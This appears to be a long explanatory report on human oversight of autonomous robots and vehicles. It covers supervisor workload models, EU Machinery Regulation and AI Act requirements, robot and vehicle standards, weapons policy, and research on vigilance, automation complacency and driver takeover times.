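| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 14 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The model is slightly pessimistic because it ignores the fact that a waiting robot doesn't send further requests, but it is far too optimistic in treating requests as independent. If heavy rain or a faulty software update makes all twenty robots request help at once, the last one waits about nineteen minutes. While the supervisor helps one robot, she isn't watching the other nineteen, so they have almost no human-on-the-loop oversight.

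The roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simpler estimate, known as fan-out:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person needs to bring performance back up. A robot that works for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 30.

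At thirty robots, however, the supervisor is constantly busy, and in the queueing model the wait grows without limit. She could reach the ceiling given by fan-out only if each robot asked for help exactly as she finished with the last. Fan-out also leaves out the time she needs to understand each new scene, unless the measured interaction time includes it. Its greatest weakness for safety-critical robots is that neglect time is based on performance. By that measure, a robot stacking parcels at full speed needs no attention, even if it is about to reverse into someone.

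## What current rules and standards require of the human and the machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation specifies what a remote supervisor must be able to see, which orders she may give, and what the machine must do without her. It does not limit how many robots one person may supervise. On 20 January 2027 it replaces a 2006 directive that assumed every mobile machine had a driver, whether aboard, on foot beside it or at a remote control. The regulation mainly binds manufacturers, who must assess a machine's risks and then meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III before they sell it. Dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market under the old directive, so factories will probably use machines built under both sets of rules for years.

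### What a remote supervisor must see and may order

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift, whose essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. It doesn't cover fixed arms, even those with sophisticated controllers. Manufacturers must equip autonomous mobile machines, "where relevant", with a supervisory function, a remote device through which a person receives information and alerts and gives limited orders. The Regulation defines this surveillance as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch continuously.

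When the function is active, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. It must also alert her to current or impending unforeseen or dangerous situations that need her intervention. She may use it only to order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. She can't use it to steer the forklift around a pallet to finish its delivery, or to make it go faster. Someone who guides a machine's movement from a distance is a driver under the Regulation, and other requirements apply.

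A forklift can't alert the supervisor to a person it hasn't detected. The required view can help the supervisor notice that person only if it includes data the machine hasn't interpreted, such as a plain camera image.

Read literally, section 3.2.4 would prevent a supervisor who relies on a video feed from stopping the machine if the feed froze. The supervisory function may accept her orders only while she can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This restriction makes sense for orders to start or move, but it also covers orders to stop, which she may need to give because she can't see. The general rule that an emergency stop must always be available doesn't clearly solve the problem, because section 3.3.3 exempts travel from the requirements on stopping. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by having the machine stop itself when the feed fails.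 Section 1.2.1 already requires something similar for protective devices, which must stay fully effective or trigger a stop.

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could clarify this, but the explanatory notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished in November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

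### The causal test applied to the Regulation

This supervisor is on the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because the forklift, once under way, keeps moving without any contribution from her, and she can stop it.

The rule that the machine can't operate while the supervisory function is inactive requires only a device to be active, so if the supervisor falls asleep in front of a working console, the forklift keeps running. A manufacturer could define "active" to require a logged-in supervisor who confirms every few minutes that she is there. She would then be in the loop for the machine's continued operation, though not for any particular movement. The Regulation appears to allow either design, and the one without confirmation is weaker but cheaper.

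Other parts of Annex III do require a gate, and the person's position depends on what the machine is doing:

| Situation | What the manufacturer must ensure | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or restarting | The machine moves only after someone deliberately operates a control, unless an automatic start creates no hazard | In the loop, with a large exception |
| Working with a guard open or a protective device off | As a rule, dangerous parts move only while someone holds a control | In the loop throughout |
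| Remote driving | The machine stops if the driver loses control or a validation signal fails to arrive in time | In the loop for the movement |
| Autonomous travel | A remote supervisor, where relevant, can stop the machine, start it or send it to safety | On the loop |
| Self-evolving control | Someone can correct the machine at all times | On the loop, possibly only after the event |

The exception for automatic starts allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human intervention if this creates no hazardous situation. The driverless forklift can therefore set off again after waiting for a pedestrian, as long as it can detect that she has gone.

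For remote driving, section 3.3.3 requires the machine to stop automatically and immediately if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, if the driver loses control, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition legally requires a watchdog timer, though the manufacturer chooses the time. The timer stops the machine when a driver collapses only if she has to keep holding a control.

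None of these rules or standards requires the operator to approve each grasp by the warehouse arm described earlier. The warehouse may remove her from the loop if the arm can start each grasp automatically without creating a hazard. If automatic starts would create a hazard, the manufacturer must still reduce it by design or by protective devices, even when she approves each grasp. Annex III ranks those measures above warnings and training.

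### What the machine must do by itself

Under section 3.3, an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when carrying out a supervisor's order. The supervisor's orders can add protection but can't turn those functions off. For example, if a supervisor tells a forklift to move to a safe position and a colleague is standing in the way, the forklift must still stop.

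To protect people from autonomous travel, Section 3.3.3 requires that the machine either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices intended to detect any nearby human, domestic animal or other obstacle that could create a risk. The risk assessment may call for both. The instructions must also describe the intended travel and working areas and the danger zones, so the buyer knows at least part of the operating domain.

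The Regulation therefore treats the supervisor as an additional protection, so a manufacturer can't justify a weak obstacle detector on the grounds that a person is supervising the vehicle. This is consistent with the stopping distances calculated in the previous section, where a remote supervisor's command arrived after the vehicle had reached the pedestrian.

An emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards. The Regulation doesn't require one if it wouldn't reduce the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures needed to deal with the risk. A manufacturer of walking robots might rely on this exception to avoid fitting a button that simply cuts the power, but would then have to show how else it protects people near a robot that falls.

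### Limits on learning, and the records

Section 1.2.1 requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. For example, an arm may learn a better way to hold a box, but it may not learn to relax its protective stop. The same rule limits the anticipatory role of a site manager, who may lower the arm's speed but may not raise it above what the risk assessment allows.

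Three more requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.
- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year after collection.

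It is fairly easy to verify that a machine stays within its movement space, because an independent monitor can check an arm's position against a boundary. Verifying that it keeps to its defined task is harder. A vision-language-action model that accepts any written instruction has no obvious list of permitted tasks, so the manufacturer has to write one and find a way to enforce it. For example, an arm that picks up a knife instead of a box has arguably departed from its task even though it is still within its movement space.

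The requirement that correction be possible doesn't specify who must make the correction or by when. A remote update or a technician with a laptop might satisfy it. It also doesn't require anyone to notice that the machine needs correcting.

A separate log, which covers all machines, records interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. It must cover five years from each upload. Together the two records should show which software was installed on the day of an accident and, if investigators ask within a year, what the safety system decided.

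The Regulation's one-year record covers the safety systems, so if an ordinary scanner provides the protective stop, nobody has to record why the learned controller swung the arm towards a person. The Regulation also reserves both records for proving conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and gives neither the supervisor nor an injured worker a right to read them. A warehouse that wants its operator to review the day's grasps every evening will need to ask for a log beyond what the law requires.

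### Attention as a design constraint

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to eliminate fatigue and psychological stress or reduce them to the minimum possible, taking account of principles that include avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration and avoiding a work rate determined by the machine. A machine with self-evolving behaviour should also, where relevant, communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them to operators in a comprehensible way.

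Having someone watch twenty camera feeds all day conflicts with the first principle. The three-second veto on the warehouse arm conflicts with the second, because the arm determines when the operator must judge and how long she has. Having her approve each grasp is better in this respect, at least if nobody penalises her for delaying the arm.

These are principles to take into account, not outright prohibitions, so a manufacturer can argue that some monitoring is unavoidable. But they make it hard to claim that a robot is safe because a person will watch it closely for hours. They also explain why section 3.2.4 relies on alerts. The next section examines the evidence on whether people respond well to alerts after a long quiet period.

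The duty to explain planned actions is the hardest to meet with a learned controller. The controller can display a target object and perhaps a short stretch of predicted motion. If it also generates a written reason for the motion, that reason may sound plausible but not be the actual cause, so the operator could become more confident without understanding the robot any better.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, and how machinery left its reach

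The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own rule on human oversight, Article 14, for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As appropriate, the people concerned must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice anomalies
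- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene in the system's operation, and it sets conditions on that person's capacity to do so. It does not require a robot to wait for approval before acting. It requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and even that rule has exceptions for police and border authorities.

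Until July 2026, the Act was going to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Its Annex I lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply in full to products under Section A laws, but they reach manufacturers of products under Section B laws only through the product law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B, stating that the Act and machinery law might overlap and that the sector needed simpler rules.

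The amendment requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the Commission adopts and that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and some of its rules on quality management, logs and monitoring after sale. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to products still in Section A.

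EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer will, in principle, be spared having to assess its AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law. It also stresses that the requirements for high-risk AI have not been abandoned.

The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by the autumn of 2026. Parliament and the Council have two months to object after they receive an act, and can extend this by another two, so the Commission should finish by about the start of April 2028 to allow for the full four months. If it is late, the amendment does not bring machinery back under Article 14 in the meantime.

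Until the delegated acts apply, manufacturers must follow the old directive up to 20 January 2027 and the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements from then on. A forklift's supervisor will therefore have to be given the view and the commands that section 3.2.4 specifies, but no law will yet require the manufacturer to design against automation bias. A transitional rule lets manufacturers use AI Act standards as evidence of conformity until the machinery standards cover high-risk AI. This helps only once the AI Act standards exist, and their delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

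The move may also leave a lasting gap in the rules for organisations that use robots. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The delegated acts don't have to reflect that article, and Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers how manufacturers design and build machines. A manufacturer could therefore have to build a robot that a trained person can oversee, while no AI rule requires the warehouse using it to train anyone. General workplace safety law requires employers to train people who use dangerous equipment, and the Machinery Regulation lets member states add protections for workers, but neither specifically mentions the authority to halt a robot without asking a manager.

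### Which robots the AI Act still covers

Some robots stay under the AI Act because of the product law that applies to them, and others because of how they are used. Medical devices remain in Section A, so a surgical robot with a high-risk AI component must meet Article 14 directly from 2 August 2028. The Act also lists sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement (summarised in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*). The rules for these areas apply from 2 December 2027.

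| Robot | Main route to oversight requirements | From |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm with a learned controller and an ordinary safety scanner | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| The same arm with a high-risk learned detector that triggers the protective stop | Machinery Regulation, then the delegated acts as well | 20 January 2027, then 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Surgical robot with a high-risk AI component | AI Act and medical device law | 2 August 2028 for the AI Act |
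| Robot system that assigns tasks to workers according to their behaviour | AI Act for the task assignment, Machinery Regulation for the motion | 2 December 2027 and 20 January 2027 |
| Driverless car or civil drone | Vehicle or aviation law | Depends on the sector |

If a manufacturer has lawfully put at least one unit of a surgical robot model on the EU market before 2 August 2028, it may keep selling identical units after that date without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2030 that never had to comply with Article 14. However, if the hospital is a public authority and the robot is meant for such users, a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 applies.

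The table's first row is the most surprising. A safety-related AI system in a product is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation always requires one for products in Part A of its Annex I, such as vehicle servicing lifts. For those in Part B, such as circular saws, the manufacturer can avoid it by fully applying recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Industrial robots as such are on neither list. The delegated acts will therefore probably not cover an arm either if its protective stop relies on an ordinary scanner, even if its controller learned everything from data. The reasoning is that the scanner protects people whatever the controller does. That is reasonable for a person walking into the aisle, but weaker for dangers the scanner can't detect, such as the arm throwing a heavy object or dropping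 it on someone.

The Commission can extend both lists. In April 2026 a contractor was analysing accident data on high-risk machinery for the Commission, according to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Participants asked for the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident. The request is sensible, but the data come from inconsistent national records with limited detail, so they may reveal little about learned controllers.

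### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

Part A of Annex I requires an independent assessment of safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", including systems of this kind that a manufacturer builds into its own machines. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, must carry out the assessment, even if the manufacturer follows a standard.

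Engineers fix the weights of most learned detectors after training and before shipping, so a detector gives the same output for the same input until someone installs an update. Intertek (2025) estimates that the vast majority of deployed AI systems are static in this sense. If "self-evolving" means that a system changes itself during operation, almost none of the learned safety functions on sale would need the independent assessment.

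The wording supports that narrow reading. A frozen network doesn't evolve, and one that its manufacturer retrains hasn't evolved by itself. Annex III also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's lifecycle as "an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, which would be an odd way to describe a model that stays the same after the sale.

Intertek favours a wider, "capability-based" reading, in which the timing of the learning is not decisive. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain from this interpretation, but there are serious arguments for it. The Regulation reserves the compulsory procedure for products with a serious inherent risk that also meet a further condition, such as a lack of standards or uncertainty in the methods of risk assessment. A frozen neural network raises that uncertainty just as a changing one does, because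 nobody can tell by inspecting it how it will respond to an unfamiliar image. Section 1.2.1 also already forbids a machine to change its safety settings in hazardous ways, so if the entry covered only systems that keep learning, it would apply to a type of product that few careful manufacturers would dare to sell.

The last argument shows only that the narrow category would be small. It wouldn't be empty, because section 1.2.1 permits changes that can't lead to a hazard, and legislators sometimes regulate a rare product because it is new and dangerous. On balance, the narrow reading fits the wording better, though the wider one is closer to the purpose.

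How much the choice of reading matters depends on whether the detector is sold separately or as part of a robot. A person-detecting device sold separately is on a different list, Part B of Annex I. Its manufacturer may certify its own product only if it fully applies harmonised standards (standards the European Commission has recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. The Commission's minutes confirm that a notified body must otherwise assess the device. Until such a standard covers learned detection, a frozen detector sold by itself will probably need this outside assessment under either reading. A robot manufacturer that develops a similar detector as an integral part of its own arm may need it only under the wider reading.

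Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission's machinery experts endorsed four chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026, on cybersecurity and control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The group writing the drafts on AI safety functions had not yet fully approved them. The guide won't bind courts. Notified bodies have a recommendation on the two AI entries, sheet 00.513 in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A manufacturer can ask its assessor how it applies the sheet.

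Industry associations wanted to postpone the compulsory assessment until at least 24 months after the guide had covered the subject. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions. The requirement will therefore apply from January 2027 with its key term still open to interpretation. For a manufacturer with a frozen detector, it is safer to go to a notified body, because an authority that adopts the wider reading could later order the product off the market. According to the European Commission's minutes, a cheaper option for manufacturers that hold a certificate under the old directive is a supplementary certificate covering only AI safety.

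### ISO 10218 and the robots it leaves out

The Machinery Regulation requires a control system to be safe and reliable but gives no failure rates. Manufacturers take those from standards. The standards are voluntary, but a machine that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing standards under the new Regulation.

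The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, workpiece and surroundings. By default, the standard requires protective stops, which work without human judgement, to be more reliable (performance level d) than emergency stops, which a supervisor triggers by pressing a button (performance level c).

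The grade covers the circuit behind the button, not how often the operator will notice the danger in time. An approval screen for a learned controller has no default grade. If a manufacturer relies on the operator's approval to protect people, it has to treat the approval circuit as a safety function and choose a grade through its own risk assessment. It also has to explain why an operator who has approved five hundred good grasps would reject a bad one.

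The standard is for industrial settings. It excludes, among others, military and police robots, underwater, airborne and space robots, medical robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. It covers an arm that packs boxes in a warehouse, but may not cover the same arm serving coffee at a railway station. In that case, the manufacturer can use methods from the standard, but can't claim that it covers the risks of children leaning over the counter.

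The established standard for service robots is ISO 13482 from 2014, which covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and machines that help people walk. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. ISO developed the 2014 version around machines with a limited set of functions, before vision-language-action models existed, so it is poorly suited to a household robot that accepts any spoken request.

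Humanoid robots pose a further problem because many of the usual safety functions depend on the machine staying stable without power. In 2025 an ISO working group began drafting ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. The group has the difficult task of defining a protective stop for a machine that falls when it stops. Until there is a standard definition, manufacturers have to justify the safety of their robots from their own risk assessments. The simplest solution is to keep people out of the area in which the robot could fall, but a humanoid that can only work behind a fence loses one of its main selling points.

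### Driverless road vehicles

The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles that fall under EU vehicle approval law, so the rules on overseeing driverless cars come from traffic and vehicle law. These rules differ noticeably from one another.

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervision", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. The vehicle must be able to drive without this person constantly monitoring it. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre, sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it, and waits for approval.

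German law requires the supervisor's approval only for an unusual kind of manoeuvre, after the car has already made itself as safe as it can. She has plenty of time to decide, unlike a supervisor with a three-second veto. For ordinary driving, the law requires that she be able to switch the automated driving system off. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre she specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. Similarly, EU rules require a forklift to keep performing its safety functions under a supervisor's orders. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

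Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that is safe only because someone is ready to grab the wheel therefore can't qualify as self-driving. The car must be able to drive safely and legally without being watched, and the Act doesn't require a human to approve or override its driving. The safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

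Under the British Act, some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", who must take over after a transition demand. For journeys without one, a licensed operator, which is an organisation rather than an individual, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves the details of staffing and remote assistance largely to regulations and licence conditions.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on suitable roads while a driver remains available. It requires that the driver be able to override the system by steering or braking. When the system asks her to take over, it must keep driving while it waits for her response. If she doesn't respond, it brings the car to a stop, but it may not normally begin this emergency manoeuvre until ten seconds after the request. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems has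 since been in preparation. It relies mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. Because it also covers vehicles without a driver, it doesn't make human approval before the system acts, or a driver's ability to override it, a general condition of safety.

The British approach is realistic about human reaction times. If a vehicle needs someone watching it to prevent collisions, the law should treat it as a vehicle with a driver. The weakness of this approach is that a regulator must decide before deployment whether the car is safe enough without anyone watching. Germany's supervisor doesn't solve that problem either, since the supervisor isn't watching most of the time, but can help when the traffic rules leave the vehicle stuck.

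### Weapons

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act covers military robots. The best-known rule on overseeing them is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It is an internal policy, not a statute, so the department can change it or waive parts of it.

The 2023 text requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a person to approve each shot or to be able to stop it. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area, the time and the type of target, then launch the weapon and have no further contact with it. In Baum and Laux's terms, a person who sets such limits for a particular deployment has an anticipatory role at most, and has no synchronous control over the weapon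 if she can't recall it.

The US government has defended the flexible wording in UN talks, arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and that an automated system can sometimes carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual control. That is plausible for a gun that intercepts incoming rockets, because waiting for a person to approve each shot would take too long. Critics reply that the word "appropriate" gives outsiders no way to show that a weapon has too little oversight. Both points seem right, since the wording allows good designs that a rigid rule would forbid but can't by itself rule out bad ones.

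US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. The second option puts a human in the loop, but only when the weapon reaches the limits of its permitted mission. The directive also defines a class of operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

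Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces field them. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The reviewers approve a type of weapon, along with its testing and safeguards, and thousands of later engagements may depend on their decision. Their approval protects people only to the extent that the test conditions resemble those in which soldiers eventually use the weapon.

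## Experiments on people who supervise automated machines

The rules on remote supervision assume that a person can notice a danger, or respond to an alert, after hours without incident. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1940s, but mostly with clocks, gauges and simulators, so most of the evidence about robot supervisors comes from studies of people supervising other things.

### Long watches

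At the request of Britain's Royal Air Force, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial and report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Psychologists call this decline in accuracy the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of research on it and describe it as ubiquitous.

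Researchers still disagree about what changes when performance declines. The warehouse operator's sensitivity, her ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, may fall, so that she becomes worse at telling a hand in the bin from a glove. Her criterion, which is how sure she has to be before she reports a signal, may rise, so that she can still tell them apart but hesitates to press the button when in doubt. She may also have stopped looking at the screen.

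Early experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion rose but sensitivity didn't fall, while a competing group using a clock test found that sensitivity did fall. Klein and Feltmate report that later researchers have challenged the evidence for a loss of sensitivity, partly because a watcher who looks away for a while can produce much the same data. The remedy depends on which of the two changes. A clearer picture helps an operator who can't tell a hand from a glove, but one who hesitates needs permission to stop the arm without having to justify it. A manager who complains about needless stops will probably raise the operator's criterion further.

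These experiments also present far more signals than a robot supervisor would see. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three typical results from experiments with about thirty signals an hour. In another experiment, targets appeared in 2% to 36% of displays, and people caught a smaller share of them when they were rarer. A supervisor who sees one real danger a month is far outside that range. The Machinery Regulation's advice to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration therefore has good support, although these results are not enough to set a maximum shift length.

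### Machines that seldom fail

Good automation can make the person supervising it worse at catching its errors. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a test of this with 24 adults on a simulated flight task. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. They knew that the computer sometimes missed a malfunction and that they had ten seconds to catch it themselves.

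Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half the participants, the computer consistently caught either 14 or 9 of them. For the others, it alternated between these two levels. Participants with variable automation soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed, while those with constant automation continued to detect far fewer. When the computer stopped correcting malfunctions for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but never did as well as the variable group.

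It made no significant difference whether the constant automation caught 14 malfunctions or only 9. People seem to have decided early how far to trust the computer and then stopped checking whether they were right. The researchers thought that even with automation at least 99% reliable, complacency could still limit how well person and computer perform together after a total breakdown, but they didn't test such levels.

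*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the published version of this research, reports two experiments with 40 participants. The difference between constant and variable automation emerged after about twenty minutes. It disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch, and they then detected failures very efficiently. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on where people directed their attention when other work competed for it. A warehouse that asks the operator to print labels between grasps recreates the condition in which people missed failures. Removing the other work brings back the monotony of Mackworth's clock, though the half-hour sessions in these experiments were probably too short for monotony to impair detection much.

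### Recovering control

People who have been watching a machine may also be slow to take over once they know it has failed. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In an experiment published in 1995, an expert system (a program that applies written rules) took over decisions in a navigation task. When it failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do, and how much control they had kept also made a difference. Endsley and Kaber followed this up with thirty people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automating the execution of the task helped most while everything worked, but people who took no part in the execution recovered worse from a failure.

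In another experiment from the 1992 report, however, people performed no worse when they took back an automated task. The 24 young adults alternated between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one task automated. Each group had only six people, though, and ten minutes is little time to lose familiarity with a task. Participants reported only 25% to 50% of the automation's small deviations, depending on the task.

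A meta-analysis covered eighteen experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the degrees within each experiment and correlated the ranks with the results. A correlation of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown. It got worse with more automation in five of them, and three showed no clear effect.

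People's performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when the machine chose the action instead of only analysing the situation. Among six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six appear to have measured a breakdown at all. The boundary still matters for the choice between approval and veto, because the warehouse arm chooses the grasp under both arrangements. Even an operator who approves every grasp no longer chooses it, and choosing seems to be the part of the work that keeps people prepared.

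One robotics experiment supports the same conclusion. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal scenarios, with different stages of the task automated. The meta-analysis includes an experiment by the same four researchers that was unpublished at the time and is probably this one. In that experiment, more automation brought the largest gain in routine performance of any study in the meta-analysis and the largest loss of situation awareness, or knowledge of what the system is doing.

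Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis selected its experiments reasonably, but doubt that such results can predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather build knowledge by observing complex systems directly. Their objection is fair as applied to predicting how a particular control room will perform. It is weaker against the modest claim that a supervisor who only watches may be poorly prepared when the robot fails, since that claim is a reason to test supervisors under realistic conditions.

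### How long drivers take to respond

Driving provides the largest body of measurements. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from a request to take over, or a critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Most were near the short end of that range, and a few were much longer.

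Part of this variation reflects how much time drivers thought they had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown. In an emergency some of them would surely have responded sooner, but the data can't show how many. Comparisons within the same study are more informative:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds | Statistically significant |
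| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 seconds | Statistically significant |
| A request, instead of only a visible event | −0.58 seconds | Statistically significant |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 seconds | Five studies or fewer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds | Five studies or fewer |

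The effect of practice makes these figures hard to apply to a real emergency. Participants often take over several times in an hour, whereas a supervisor may see months of normal operation before facing a first serious failure. A robot that doesn't recognise the danger also sends no takeover request, so the supervisor gets no alert when one is most needed.

Average takeover times hide how slow some drivers are. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator who either monitored the car or read a newspaper, with no urgent reason to take over. Drivers reading the newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 miles an hour, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels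 about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. The requests to take over came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, so even the slowest driver was probably expecting one.

Takeover times do not measure whether a driver understood the traffic when she took over. Many studies count a hand on the wheel as a takeover, even if the driver needs several more seconds to see which lane is free. Martens and Zhang (2020) make this point about their own meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. They add that individual times could have been much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

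### Why the slow tail matters

A safety claim about a human supervisor has to say how often she will be too late. The average says little about this. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5. If they followed a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, almost nobody would need more than ten seconds. Reaction times are skewed, however, and Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, which has a longer slow tail, fitted their averages better. Applying both curves to the same hypothetical drivers gives very different answers:

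| Time available | Too late under a normal curve | Too late under a log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 1 in 260 | 1 in 47 |
| 10 seconds | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 370 |

UN Regulation No. 157 normally makes a car wait the same ten seconds for its driver to respond before it begins an emergency stop. If a fleet makes a million requests a year, about 2,700 would still be unanswered by then under the log-normal curve. Neither curve includes drivers who never respond because they have fainted or fallen asleep.

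The performance levels for safety functions allow a rough comparison, though they grade equipment, not people. Suppose each car asks for help once in 100 hours, and a driver who takes more than ten seconds to respond is too late. At one late response in 370 requests, drivers would fail about 2.7 times in 100,000 hours. For equipment, this rate would correspond to level a, the weakest. Claiming a higher level would require an automatic fallback for the slowest drivers.

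Small experiments can't rule out occasional late responses. If all 26 drivers in a test responded in time, the true share of late responses could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. To show that no more than one takeover in a thousand is late, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 independent takeovers, none of them late. That is roughly two-thirds of the total number of participants in all 129 studies. The drivers, alerts and traffic in the test would also have to resemble those the claim covers.

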